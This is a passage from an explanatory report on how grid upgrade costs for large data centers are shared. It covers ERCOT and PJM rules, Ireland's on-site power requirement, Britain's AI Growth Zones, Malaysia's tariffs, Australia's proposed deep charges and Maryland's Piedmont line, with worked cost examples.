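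Before blackouts start, ERCOT can have utilities order some customers of 75 MW or more to run their backup generators or cut their demand. This applies to customers whose generators can supply at least half of their demand, and only once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy. The law also creates a voluntary service that pays customers of that size to cut demand with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut demand when power prices rise cannot join, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for cuts it would get anyway.

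The strictest terms apply to data centers built beside an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the first contested case, in which a 260 MW data center planned with Google would share a grid connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm. In July 2026 the Texas commission approved the plan on condition that the data center can shut off completely within 30 minutes in an emergency, without being paid for doing so. The data center also may not join any program that pays customers to reduce demand.

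A neighboring data center behind the same wind farm was already under a similar order, so the two together must be able to cut 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce. The companies called this double-counting. The commission answered that if only one data center shut off, the other would use all of the wind farm's output, leaving none for the grid. The companies also argued that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and cause data loss. The commission treated that as a commercial risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection.

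Emergency cuts help prevent blackouts but do not necessarily save money on wires. ERCOT orders them when power is short across the system, which may not be when a particular line is full. A planner can leave out a new substation only if the data center must also cut its power use in response to local grid limits, as controllable loads in Batch Zero are meant to do.

### Generating power on site

A data center with its own power plant can draw little or nothing from the grid. The IEA expects around 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the planned US projects had begun clearing land or building. Ireland's regulator requires on-site or nearby power for new data center connections, but in most places developers can choose whether to include it.

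A data center with no grid connection needs spare generators, because some will always be broken or under maintenance and because the computers' demand changes quickly. The IEA estimates that the developer must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center uses, or 650 to 850 MW for a 500 MW data center. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site power is necessarily faster at large scale.

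A site with no grid connection avoids all grid charges, but most developers would rather have a connection, and many that build their own power plant will want to keep one as backup. The grid company then has to be ready to supply a customer that seldom draws power from it.

### Who pays for backup

Suppose a 500 MW data center has its own power plant, which is out of service 5 percent of the time, or 438 hours a year. During those hours the data center draws 500 MW from the grid, or 219,000 megawatt-hours in total. The ordinary network charge is $10 per kilowatt a month, which works out to about $13.70 per megawatt-hour for a customer that draws 500 MW all year.

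| How the grid company charges | Data center pays per year |
|---|---|
| For the 500 MW it may need | $60 million |
| For the energy it draws, at $13.70 per megawatt-hour | $3 million |
| For its draw at the yearly peak, when its own plant is running | $0 |

If the company has to keep 500 MW of lines and substations ready, they cost the same whether the data center uses them for 438 or 8,760 hours a year. If the company charges the data center only for energy, other customers have to pay the remaining $57 million a year.

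The full $60 million can be too much, though, because on-site plants rarely all fail at once. If ten such sites share a grid and their outages are independent, three or more will be out together only about 1.2 percent of the time, or 100 hours a year. A company that could cut them off in those hours would need to reserve shared capacity for only two of the ten, which would cost $120 million a year, or $12 million per site. Each site would still need its own full-size line to the shared grid. The company also should not rely too heavily on outages being independent, because a freeze that interrupted the gas supply could stop many plants together.

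Texas has charged many such sites for transmission based on their draw at the peak. Moorty notes in *Co-Located Load Generation in ERCOT* that a site with its own generation pays according to its net draw in the four peak intervals, which can save it more than $50,000 per megawatt a year. For 500 MW, that is over $25 million a year. The minimum charge that the Texas commission proposed in July would recover some of those savings.

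PJM's firm and non-firm contract demand services let a data center choose how much backup to pay for. PJM (2026) told FERC in April that the non-firm service would be available when the on-site plant is out. Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* adds that every such customer must pay for regulation, which keeps supply and demand matched from moment to moment, and for black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

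Non-firm backup is cheap because PJM does not have to build anything for it. But the price is fair to other customers only if PJM actually refuses service when the grid is full, because a data center that expects an exception in an emergency is getting firm service at a discount.

### Objections to flexibility and on-site power

Data center operators have long been reluctant to reduce their power use. Norris and colleagues point to contracts that penalize interruptions, buildings shared by many tenants, and payments too small to justify the effort. Operators also earn nothing from expensive chips while they are idle.

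A faster connection can outweigh that loss. A data center that waits two years for a substation loses 17,520 hours of operation. At Duke's lowest limit, it would lose the equivalent of 22 hours a year, so the cuts would take about 800 years to add up to the same loss, or 40 years at the 5 percent limit. The comparison leaves out penalties, damaged equipment and the cost of batteries, but it suggests that many developers would accept some flexibility to get connected sooner, though they have less reason to where the grid already has room.

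The balance may also shift as AI companies use a smaller share of their computing for training and more for answering users. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that using a model already accounts for about 60 percent of its yearly energy and training it for about 30 percent. A delay may matter less for agents that work for hours without supervision than for chatbots.

Air pollution is a stronger objection to running generators than to pausing work. Diesel generators emit soot and nitrogen oxides, and Texas's law on emergency cuts does not let data centers exceed emissions limits. Total emissions depend heavily on how long the generators run. Supplying a 500 MW data center for 22 hours takes 11,000 megawatt-hours, while an on-site gas plant that supplies it all year generates about 400 times as much electricity. Gas is cleaner than diesel per unit of power, but people near the plant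 would be exposed to its emissions every day.

Data centers that build on-site gas plants also compete with utilities for turbines and fuel. A data center that buys 850 MW of turbines to serve 500 MW of demand ties up equipment that a grid could use more fully, because grid customers share backup plants. If the added demand for gas raises its price, other customers pay more for generation, even though they avoid the cost of new wires.

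When a data center that already pays for the grid switches to its own power plant, other customers can end up paying more. In the earlier example with $200 million a year of upgrades, households would pay $960 million instead of $800 million if the data center left and owed nothing more. A long contract with a minimum demand charge would postpone that increase.

When a data center takes over the output of an existing power plant, the lines that used to carry that power may sit partly idle while customers keep paying for them. In Texas, the data center and the plant's owner can be liable for the cost if a shared line carries at least 25 percent less power than expected as a result. In the wind farm case, ERCOT found no such lines, so the commission has not yet had to decide how much a departing payer owes.

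## Who pays in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region

Some data centers need network upgrades even if they are flexible or generate their own power, and countries divide the cost of those upgrades differently. A shallow connection charge covers only the new customer's own link to the grid, so all customers pay for network upgrades through their network charges. A deep connection charge also covers the upgrades the connection requires.

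### How shallow and deep charges change the bill

Suppose a data center needs its own $20 million line and a new $100 million substation on the shared grid. It accounts for 10 percent of peak demand and pays 10 percent of all network charges. The table uses the earlier assumptions for the substation. Even if the data center buys the substation, grid customers pay about $3 million a year for the substation's upkeep and property tax.

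| Connection charge | Data center pays on connection | Data center's first-year network charge for the substation | Other customers' first-year charge | Investment still to recover if the data center closes after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | $20 million | $1.4 million | $12.8 million | $75 million |
| Link plus half the upgrade | $70 million | $0.9 million | $7.8 million | $37.5 million |
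| Deep | $120 million | $0.3 million | $2.7 million | None |

A deep charge encourages developers to build where the grid has room, but it can treat similar customers very differently. If an old substation has 50 MW to spare, the first 50 MW data center to apply pays nothing for that capacity. The next applicant may have to buy a new substation, even though later customers will use most of it. A regulator can reduce the unfairness by making those later customers reimburse the applicant for part of the price.

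Shallow charges are easier to predict and suit small customers, who could rarely afford a substation. Under rules that Ofgem adopted in 2022, most new customers on Britain's distribution networks have paid only for their own link since April 2023. But with shallow charges, one very large customer can add a lot to everyone's network charges.

### Ireland's data centers and household network charges

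Data centers used 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). Homes used 28 percent. A parliamentary committee heard in September that data centers could use about 35 percent by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

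Ireland restricted new data center connections for four years. In November 2021 its regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The CRU said it did not want a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry says in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were strict enough to create one in practice. The restrictions mainly affected the area around Dublin, where most of Ireland's data centers are.

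Data centers' electricity consumption in Ireland still rose 91 percent, from about 4,010 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,660 in 2025, according to annual totals added up from the national statistics office's quarterly figures (CSO, 2026). Data centers that already had connections probably account for most of the increase, since a site can take years to fill with computers. A country that stops accepting new connection applications may therefore still need upgrades for data centers it has already agreed to supply.

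The argument over who pays for the Irish grid intensified in July 2025, when the regulator, CRU, published draft estimates of network charges up to 2030. The table uses figures from its *Price Review Six Impact Analysis Note* (2025) for a typical household and an extra-large user, a category that includes data centers.

| | Household | Extra-large user |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly electricity use | 3,682 kWh | 190 million kWh |
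| Network charges, 2024–25 | €374 | €6.48 million |
| Network charges per kWh | 10.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Transmission part per kWh | 3.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Expected change by 2029–30 | 8% to 21% more | 3% to 18% less |

Households pay three times as much per kWh, but nearly all of the difference comes from distribution charges. The CRU gives the same reason for the expected changes. Much of the new investment is in distribution, which smaller customers use more, while very large users mainly pay transmission charges, which the CRU expected to fall.

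The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. Between 2020–21 and 2024–25, network charges rose by 167 percent for the extra-large user and 35 percent for the household. Under the draft estimates, the extra-large user would still pay 118 to 158 percent more in 2029–30 than in 2020–21, while the household would pay 46 to 64 percent more. Actual bills may differ, partly because the CRU left out a correction for years when grid companies collected too little from large users.

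The final decision was less favorable to households. According to Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin politician, the regulator's final estimates were increases of 15 to 28 percent for households and reductions of 6 to 20 percent for extra-large users. Her main objection, in *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies*, is that the regulator listed twelve causes of higher grid costs without mentioning data centers.

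Fergal Mulligan, who chairs the CRU, told a parliamentary committee that data centers "carry their fair proportion of network charges", according to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. A report covered in The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) concluded the opposite. The nearly equal transmission charges per kWh support Mulligan's claim, at least on how the grid's average cost is shared. But Boylan is right that the regulator's categories do not show how much data centers added to that cost, so nobody can tell whether existing customers would have paid less without them.

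CRU (2026) approved a further increase in grid charges of about €41 for a typical household in the year from October 2026. The revenue that grid companies may collect rose by 18.4 percent for distribution but only 8.1 percent for transmission. Household charges rise fastest when distribution revenue grows faster than transmission revenue.

The Irish dispute is about wholesale power prices as well as grid charges. A study for two campaign groups, CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres*, estimates that data centers added €715 million to households' wholesale power costs between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 per household a year, by making expensive gas plants set the market price more often. This is a generation cost, so a deep connection charge would not have prevented it.

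### Ireland's requirement for on-site or nearby power

The CRU replaced the 2021 restrictions in December 2025. New data centers that can draw 10 MW or more must now provide generators or batteries of their own, or contract with someone who will. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the main conditions:

- The equipment must be on site or electrically close to the data center, with its own grid connection and meter.
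- Its capacity must match the most power the data center may draw, after a deduction for the times when it is likely to be unavailable.
- The data center cannot increase its draw to the full amount until the equipment is working. If the equipment later proves unreliable, the grid company will lower the data center's limit.
- Within six years of connecting, the data center must match at least 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland.

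The policy states the thresholds in megavolt-amperes, which are close to megawatts for this purpose. If the system operator counts a gas plant at 80 percent of its capacity, a data center that may draw 100 MW needs a 125 MW plant. Several data centers may be able to share a plant.

The requirement helps Ireland's power supply more than its grid network. Because the equipment must take part in the electricity market, a gas plant may stand idle on a windy day when power is cheap. The data center then draws all its electricity from the grid, and the lines must be able to carry it. Separately, the policy has grid companies consider whether the local network is constrained before they offer a connection.

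Large data centers also pay network charges for the power they use, so they help fund the shared grid even if they build a power plant next door. Smaller ones, between 1 and 10 MW, must put their generation behind their own meter, which lets them avoid some network charges that other customers may then have to cover.

Developers gain a route to a connection after four years without one, and other customers get some protection from paying for power plants built for data centers. Grid and gas companies identified a potential 5.8 GW of new data center demand, close to the country's record winter peak, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025).

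The electricity industry's trade association, EAI (2026), says the policy moves part of the responsibility for a secure supply from central planners to individual customers. This makes it clearer who pays, but many separate plants may cost the country more than fewer shared ones, because customers on a grid can share backup capacity.

Three environmental groups sued the CRU in April 2026. They argue that the policy breaks Irish and European law and would commit the country to expensive, polluting gas for years, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The CRU's lawyers told the High Court in November that the regulator's primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

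The policy could also move the problem of dividing network costs from electricity to gas, since regulators have to divide the cost of gas pipes among customers too. The Irish Examiner's *Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas* reports a CRU calculation that 17 planned data centers would use as much gas as about 2.6 million homes. The CRU has proposed new terms for data centers.

So far the policy's effects have mostly been administrative. EirGrid, the grid operator, published its new application process in May 2026 (*Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3*, 2026), so any data centers built under it are probably still years away. In October, industry lobbyists were still complaining that connection delays deterred investment (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026). The regulator has not yet set out a framework for flexible connections,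 which might let some data centers connect without waiting for new lines.

### Great Britain's connection queue and AI Growth Zones

Britain used to offer grid connections roughly in the order developers applied. In 2025 it began to prioritize projects that were ready to build and that the system needed. The first round mostly concerned power plants and batteries. According to CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), the government has since proposed further reform for customers that connect directly to the transmission network, including the largest data centers.

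The UK government also favors data centers in AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants AI data centers built and offers help with planning, grid connections and electricity prices. Its *Delivering AI Growth Zones* estimates that these measures could connect a data center up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW site up to £80 million a year on electricity.

Connecting one customer faster can delay another, and that delay does not appear on any bill. If a line has room for one 500 MW customer in 2028 and a data center moves ahead of a factory, the factory has to wait unless the reform also creates new capacity or removes projects from the queue that developers had already given up on.

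The price discounts vary by location, with proposed caps of £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in northeast England. At the Scottish rate, £80 million a year corresponds to 3.3 million megawatt-hours, or what a 500 MW data center would use at about 76 percent of full power. The discounts are due to start in April 2027, according to *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027* by the energy supplier Drax.

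The discounts favor Scotland because the grid is short of capacity farther south. When the lines to England are full, the system operator pays Scottish wind farms to turn down and other power plants, usually south of the bottleneck, to turn up. These payments are called constraint costs. ScotlandIS, a Scottish technology trade body, says they had reached £1.2 billion in 2025 by the time the government announced the discounts, and expects them to rise to £3 billion a year. A data center north of the bottleneck can use some of the wind power that would otherwise go to waste.

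Fintan Slye, who heads the system operator, said in NESO's *Growing energy demand in Scotland could help lower long term bills* (2026) that decisions about where large customers connect should be part of long-term planning for the whole energy system.

Whether the discount pays for itself depends on how often the lines are full. Suppose each megawatt-hour used in Scotland saves £100 in constraint costs when the lines are full and nothing at other times. If they are full 30 percent of the time, a data center that runs steadily saves an average of £30 per megawatt-hour, which is more than the £24 discount. If new lines reduced that to 10 percent, the average saving would fall to £10, and the discount would cost other people £14 per megawatt-hour, or about £47 million a year for the 500 MW data center.

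The government says discounts should be "commensurate" with the savings, which would prevent such a loss if officials recalculated the discounts often. But developers deciding whether to build in Scotland want to know their discount many years in advance. The government still has to reconcile frequent recalculation with developers' need for predictable discounts, and decide how to measure the savings.

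The data centers would gain most directly, and customers elsewhere in Britain would gain if constraint payments fell by more than the discounts. In *So here is the future for Scotland*, written for the campaign group Scotland Against Spin, Rachel Connor (2026) objects that the plan moves planning decisions from local authorities to central government. She also criticizes it for not mentioning environmental effects, including those of additional grid infrastructure. If a data center needs new local lines, their cost offsets some of the savings from using surplus wind power.

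British customers are already paying for a large grid expansion. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Investor Call* (2025) estimates that the regulator's latest spending decisions will raise yearly network charges by £108 between 2025/26 and 2031 but save about £80 on other parts of the bill, a net increase of about £28. By comparison, an £80 million discount for one data center would cost each of Britain's roughly 28 million households about £3 a year if households paid all of it and constraint costs did not fall.

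### Waiting lists in the Netherlands

The Dutch grid is congested in many places, so at busy times the lines cannot carry the extra power new customers want. Thousands of businesses are waiting for a new or larger connection. The country has also restricted where developers can build data centers, Global Issues reports.

A waiting list protects existing customers from stranded costs, because the grid company builds less for demand that may never arrive, and if one applicant withdraws, another can use the capacity. But businesses on the list bear costs that don't appear in anyone's network charges. For example, a bakery that cannot connect an electric oven keeps paying for gas or delays its expansion.

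Limiting data center sites helps smaller applicants. A 100 MW data center takes as much grid capacity as 500 bakeries that need 0.2 MW each, so rejecting one can make room for many small projects on the same part of the grid. The limits also leave developers with fewer sites and may reduce investment in the country.

The Dutch waiting list for grid access can shrink only if grid companies build more, applicants give up or customers become more flexible. Network charges have been rising as the companies expand, so existing customers are paying to make room for those on the list. The Netherlands therefore has both higher charges and long waits, and the balance between them depends on how quickly the companies can build.

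### The European Union's Grids Package

On 10 December 2025, the European Commission proposed the European Grids Package, a set of laws and guidance. The laws would revise EU rules on cross-border energy infrastructure and speed up permits. The package's aims include better coordinated planning and fairer cost sharing, according to the Commission's *European grids*.

The cost sharing in the package is mainly between countries. EUbusiness explains that a project's benefits can extend well beyond the territory where it is built, so customers in that territory could pay more than their fair share. Suppose a €1 billion line runs mostly through one country, which receives only 30 percent of the benefits. That country would pay €800 million if each country paid for the part on its own land, but €300 million if the countries divided the cost by benefit.

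PJM has the same problem with lines that cross its member states, and in both cases the solution leaves open which customers pay. Once a country knows its share, its regulator still decides how to divide the €300 million between households and data centers. If the line is needed because of data centers in the neighboring country, the agreement can make that country pay more, but it does not identify the customers responsible.

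The package would also let planners group projects and finance them through a company set up for the purpose, which could attract private investors. That might lower borrowing costs, but customers would still repay the investment.

The accompanying guidance may matter more for data centers in the short run. According to the European Hydrogen Observatory's *Grids Package* (2026), it recommends connecting projects on a "first-ready, first-served" basis, with clear tests of how advanced each project is, deadlines, and penalties for missing them. These measures resemble the American rules against speculative requests, but the guidance does not bind national governments.

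Agence Europe's *Grids Package* (2026) reports that France, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Bulgaria criticized the EU's grids package in May. The member states nevertheless agreed on a common position in June. Balkan Green Energy News' *Council of the European Union agrees position on energy grids package* (2026) says that position would let governments treat an authority's silence as approval at certain stages of the permit process. Before the proposals could become law, the European Parliament still had to vote on them and negotiate a final text with the member states.

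The UN Economic Commission for Europe warned in September 2026 that there is no consistent framework for dividing the cost of grid upgrades among data center developers, electricity companies and consumers. It was concerned that the lack of clear rules could delay necessary investment, according to Global Issues. It also said regulators know too little about how large sites use electricity in real time. Even with a consistent framework, regulators would need that information to work out how much a data center adds to peak demand.

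The commission's warning about uncertainty does not favor one way of dividing costs. Investment can go ahead under either a shallow or a deep charge if everyone knows the rule before the developer chooses a site. Delay is more likely when a grid company won't build until it knows who will pay and the developer won't commit until it knows the price.

### Malaysia's 2025 electricity tariff

Malaysia has raised electricity prices for its largest users instead of trying to trace each grid upgrade to one customer. On 1 July 2025, Peninsular Malaysia replaced tariffs based on type of business with tariffs based on connection voltage. Bills now list energy, capacity, network and retail charges separately, according to SoyaCincau (2025).

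Malaysia's average base price for electricity rose nearly 14 percent, from 39.95 to 45.40 sen (hundredths of a ringgit) per kWh. The regulator, the Energy Commission, still expected the average cost of electricity to fall by up to 19 percent. The base price excludes fuel surcharges, which probably explains the difference.

Analysts expected data centers in Malaysia to fall into a new "ultra-high voltage" category with an average price of about 60 sen per kWh, according to Tang (2025) in *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say*. At that price, a 100 MW site running at full power all year would pay about RM526 million. Gary Goh, a data center adviser, estimated that a site of that size would pay $15 million to $20 million more a year before fuel surcharges, W.Media reported in *Malaysia risks investment in data centers fleeing after power hike shock*.

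Customers at the highest voltage usually don't pay the highest price, since they need less of the distribution system. The Malaysian price also includes generation, so the increase isn't necessarily a charge for new wires.

Under the Energy Commission's "User Pays" principle, customers pay more the more electricity they use. Cost causation would instead charge a heavy user less where the grid had room. Whether data centers now pay more than it costs to serve them depends on how each part of the price compares with the actual cost of generation and the network.

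Customers who use 600 kWh a month or less are exempt from retail and fuel adjustment charges, according to The Vibes' *Nation unveils new electricity tariff structure to support energy transition goals* (2025).

The increase matters most in Johor, the state across the water from Singapore, which has Malaysia's largest cluster of data centers. Cheap electricity and available land have helped Malaysia attract companies such as Microsoft and Google. In The Star's *Malaysia data centres battle higher power costs, unclear pricing* (2025), industry officials said many companies were unprepared for the increase and unsure which price band would apply to them. Free Malaysia Today's *Industries want dialogue with govt over revised electricity rates* (2025) reports that Mahadhir Aziz, president of the Data Centre Association Malaysia, welcomed the revision but questioned the clarity and accuracy of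 the new rates.

These warnings date from the weeks around the change, so they are predictions of how investors would react and do not show that the change cost Johor any data centers. Because the same price applies across the peninsula, it gives developers no reason to build where the grid has more room, whether in Johor or another state. The current tariff period runs until December 2027, when the government can change how it divides the costs.

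### Australia's proposed charge for network upgrades

Australia is considering the clearest example of a deep connection charge. Data centers use about 2 percent of its grid electricity, but the country ranked second in the world for attractiveness to data center investors in 2024, according to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers* (2026). In March 2026 the federal government published its expectations of data center developers.

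Energy minister Chris Bowen has since asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the national electricity market, to change how large customers pay for upgrades. The law firm Mallesons explains in *Who pays for the grid?* that customers applying to connect would pay for the transmission upgrades their connections required, and the grid company would no longer pass those costs on to other customers. The change could also cover data centers that connect to a distribution network but require upgrades farther up the system.

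The request cites the example of Sydney Ring South, a transmission project. Demand from data centers in New South Wales is expected to bring it forward by three years, at an additional cost of A$1 billion. The grid would eventually have needed the project even without the data centers.

That distinction can greatly change the size of a deep charge. On the earlier assumptions, customers pay about $42 million over the first three years of a $100 million substation. If a data center made the grid company build the substation three years early, the regulator could charge the data center $42 million for the earlier date or $100 million for the whole substation. The smaller charge fits cost causation better, but it requires a credible estimate of when the company would otherwise have built the substation, and developers and grid companies have reasons to disagree about that date.

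The forecast cost can also be too low. If the data center paid $100 million in advance and the substation cost $130 million, other customers would have to pay the remaining $30 million unless the rules let the company collect it from the data center. The minister asked the AEMC to consider a way to recover such overruns, which would protect households but leave developers unsure of their final bill.

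AEMC chair Anna Collyer said Australia could not pursue the economic opportunity "at the expense of energy customers", according to W.Media's *AEMC advances data centre grid rules*. The AEMC's advice to ministers also recommends that data centers bring clean generation and be flexible. The AEMC says in *Data centres bring clean firm energy, be flexible and pay their way* that the recommendations need more design work and that federal, state and territory governments will make the policy decisions.

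Separately, the AEMC is changing technical standards. PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026) reports that draft standards would require data centers of 30 MW or more to stay connected during grid faults. If many large sites disconnected at once, the sudden drop in demand could cause a blackout. Data centers would pay for the equipment needed to stay connected, so network charges would not include this cost.

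### Who bears the risk of unused capacity

If a data center never opens, or draws much less power than planned, who bears the loss depends on the country. The table shows who would likely bear it under the main rules and proposals. Individual connection contracts could change this, for example by requiring collateral or a minimum demand charge.

| | Main rule or proposal | Who pays if the capacity goes unused |
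|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Data centers provide their own generating capacity and pay network charges | The data center or its contractor for the power plant; other customers for much of the shared grid |
| Great Britain | Discounts in certain areas; many upgrades paid for through network charges | Other customers for shared upgrades, but they pay no discount on power the data center doesn't use |
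| Netherlands | Waiting lists and limits on sites | Few people if another applicant can use the capacity |
| Malaysia | Higher electricity prices for the largest users | Other customers, if the charges on reserved capacity are too low |
| Australia (proposed) | The applicant pays for the upgrades it requires | The applicant, if it pays or provides security before construction |

The Australian proposal would protect other customers best, but only if the grid company has the money or enforceable security before it starts to build. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) says that work on the reforms includes a review of connection agreements and of financial safeguards against stranded costs.

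Malaysia's higher prices, by contrast, bring in money only from customers that connect. If two data centers of the same size are planned and only one opens, its payments may cover its own grid costs but not those of the other. The separate capacity charge can help if customers owe it on the power they reserve, rather than only on the power they draw.

Ireland's policy protects other customers from the cost of an unused power plant, but it could leave new lines idle for longer. If a grid company finishes a $100 million substation in 2029 and a turbine shortage delays the data center's gas plant until 2031, the data center may not draw its full power in the meantime. On the earlier assumptions, the substation costs about $28 million over those two years. The data center should pay for its reserved capacity during that time because it was responsible for providing the delayed equipment.

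## Costs and benefits for communities near lines and data centers

Millions of customers share the cost of a new power line through grid charges, but only some of them live near it or have it on their land. The IEA's reported warning mentioned local communities as well as consumers, and much of what communities gain or lose doesn't appear on electricity bills. For example, a farmer may lose the use of a field, while a county that hosts data centers may collect enough tax from them to lower everyone else's taxes.

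### How companies choose a route and pay for the land

In the PJM region, the grid operator decides that the grid needs a line between two points and selects a company to build it. The company compares possible routes, counts the homes, farms, wetlands and historic sites along each, and holds public meetings before picking one. In Maryland, the company then needs a certificate from the Public Service Commission, which weighs the need for the line against its effects on the economy and the environment.

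A route beside an existing line spares open countryside, but it often passes more houses because people have built along the old line for decades. Planners can most easily avoid houses by crossing fields, so the burden tends to fall on farmers.

The company usually buys an easement, a permanent right to build and maintain the line on a strip of someone else's land. The owner can still grow most crops there, but not tall trees. The owner receives a single payment and still pays property tax on the strip, according to StopPATH WV's *Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project*, a post on a blog that opposes the line.

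If an owner refuses to sell, a company with the power of eminent domain can ask a court to impose the easement. JD Supra's *The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* advises landowners that the US Constitution guarantees them "just compensation". Courts usually measure this by market value. Suppose a strip 150 feet wide and 2,000 feet long, or about 7 acres, crosses a 100-acre farm worth $15,000 an acre. If the easement removes 80 percent of the strip's value, the owner loses about $83,000. If the towers also lower the value of the other 93 acres by 5 percent, the owner loses another $70,000.

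The second amount is easier to dispute because it depends on an appraiser's opinion of how buyers feel about living near towers. A neighbor with the same view of the towers but no easement on their land usually receives nothing.

People along a power line's route may gain very little from it. The line does not connect to the farms it crosses, so a farmer beside it gets the same improvement in reliability and pays the same network charges as other customers in the area.

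### Maryland's Piedmont Reliability Project

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a proposed 67-mile, 500,000-volt line through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. It is part of a $5 billion package of lines that PJM approved in December 2023. PSEG, a New Jersey utility company, would build it. PSEG's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the cost at $424 million, which customers across PJM would share. Based on earlier assumptions about a substation, they would pay about $60 million in the first year.

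PSEG says the region needs the Maryland Piedmont power line because demand is growing and power plants are closing, including the Brandon Shores coal plant. Maryland uses about 40 percent more electricity than it generates and imports the rest. PJM has warned that the state could face "system collapse and blackouts" as soon as June 2027, according to WCBM's *PSEG plans to push back Maryland Piedmont power line completion until 2028*.

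In October 2025, opponents asked the commission to dismiss the application. According to their motion, *Response to PSEG's Letter of October 7, 2025* (2025), the line would cross 409 properties and about 1,221 acres, an average of 3 acres per property. They argue that it would damage Maryland's family farms to benefit data centers in Virginia. *As AI drives up electricity demand, rural residents get caught* (Scotten, 2025) quotes Betsy McFarland, whose three acres lie on the route: "They want to use Maryland as an extension cord."

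PSEG correctly replies that nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular customer, but PJM could still estimate how much of this line's use comes from Virginia. It already estimates how much of each zone's power flows over a line when it divides the cost between states. Maryland's dependence on imports is a better argument for the line, although it doesn't settle whether Maryland would need one this large without Virginia's data centers.

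PSEG received about 5,300 comments on the route. The most common request was to follow an existing line. The table lists PSEG's reasons for rejecting that and other alternatives.

| Alternative | PSEG's objection |
|---|---|
| Build beside the existing line | It would directly affect more than 90 homes, at least two places of worship and a school |
| Put higher-capacity wires on existing towers | Old towers limit how much capacity new wires can add, and PJM found that the region needs a new line |
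| Rebuild the existing line to carry both circuits | The old circuit would have to shut down during the work, and one accident could later disable both |
| Bury the line | It would cost far more, carry less power and prevent farming above it |
| Follow a highway | State rules restrict power lines alongside roads |

Higher payments might persuade some landowners to sell, at little cost to customers. At $15,000 an acre, the whole strip would be worth about $18 million, or 4 percent of the project's price. Doubling that would add another 4 percent. But many owners don't want to sell at any likely price. Joanne Frederick bought back her great-grandparents' land in 2020 and told the television station WBFF that the thought of losing its stream was "heartbreaking".

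Owners have caused delay most effectively by keeping surveyors off their land. State agencies wanted environmental surveys before finishing their review. PSEG offered $1,000 for temporary access, but most owners refused or didn't reply, according to PSEG's *Property Owner Engagement Timeline*. The company went to federal court, where a judge granted access in June 2025. An appeals court upheld the ruling in August 2026.

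On 4 November, dozens of landowners asked the US Supreme Court to review a federal court's decision to let surveyors onto their land. They argue that the court should not have relied on a prediction that PSEG would later gain eminent domain power, according to WCBM's *Baltimore County landowner's family legacy caught in power line court fight* (2026). The petition concerns the surveys, and the state's review continues in the meantime.

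The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026) sets hearings for 11 to 21 May 2027 and a target decision date 60 days later, about 20 July. After complaints that the public would have too little time, the commission also scheduled a Saturday hearing in each of the three counties. PSEG expects construction to take 15 to 18 months, so the line could open between October 2028 and January 2029 if the commission approves it on time.

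That is at least 16 months after the date in PJM's warning. If the region gets through those months without blackouts, opponents will say PJM exaggerated the need. But PJM could also avoid blackouts by paying old or expensive plants to keep running, which would raise the generation part of customers' bills.

### Small utilities with one very large customer

Many American towns own their electric utility, and many rural areas get power from a cooperative that belongs to its customers. A single data center can use more power than all of such a utility's other customers combined.

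Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation for a data center that closes after ten years. On the earlier assumptions, the substation would still cost the utility about $12 million the following year. A utility with a million other customers could recover that by charging each $1 a month, while one with 10,000 would have to charge $100. A town or cooperative might borrow at a lower rate than the example assumes, but it would still have to repay its lenders.

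A cooperative has no outside shareholders to absorb part of a loss. Its customers own it, so they pay the full amount.

Two aluminum smelters bought about two-thirds of the power sold by Big Rivers Electric, a cooperative in western Kentucky, until they gave notice in 2012 and 2013 that they would end their contracts. Kentucky's regulator then approved two rate increases worth roughly $90 million a year, mainly to replace the lost revenue. Most of the cost was for power plants, and smelters are more exposed to metal prices than data centers are. But a cooperative that depends on one data center has the same basic problem, because if the data center leaves, the remaining customers are too small a group to take over its payments.

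The arrangement can work very well until then. A data center that pays most of a small utility's fixed costs keeps its neighbors' rates low, but it also makes the utility more dependent on it. In Santa Clara, California, data centers use more than half of the power the municipal utility sells, but many companies own them, so the city is less exposed to any one company.

State protections often don't reach customers of small utilities. Oregon's POWER Act, for example, excludes cooperatives. A small utility's board has to negotiate collateral and minimum payments itself, often with a company that has far more lawyers. Asking the data center to buy the substation in advance is the simplest protection, because it leaves the utility with no substation debt if the data center closes.

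### Local tax revenue and state tax exemptions

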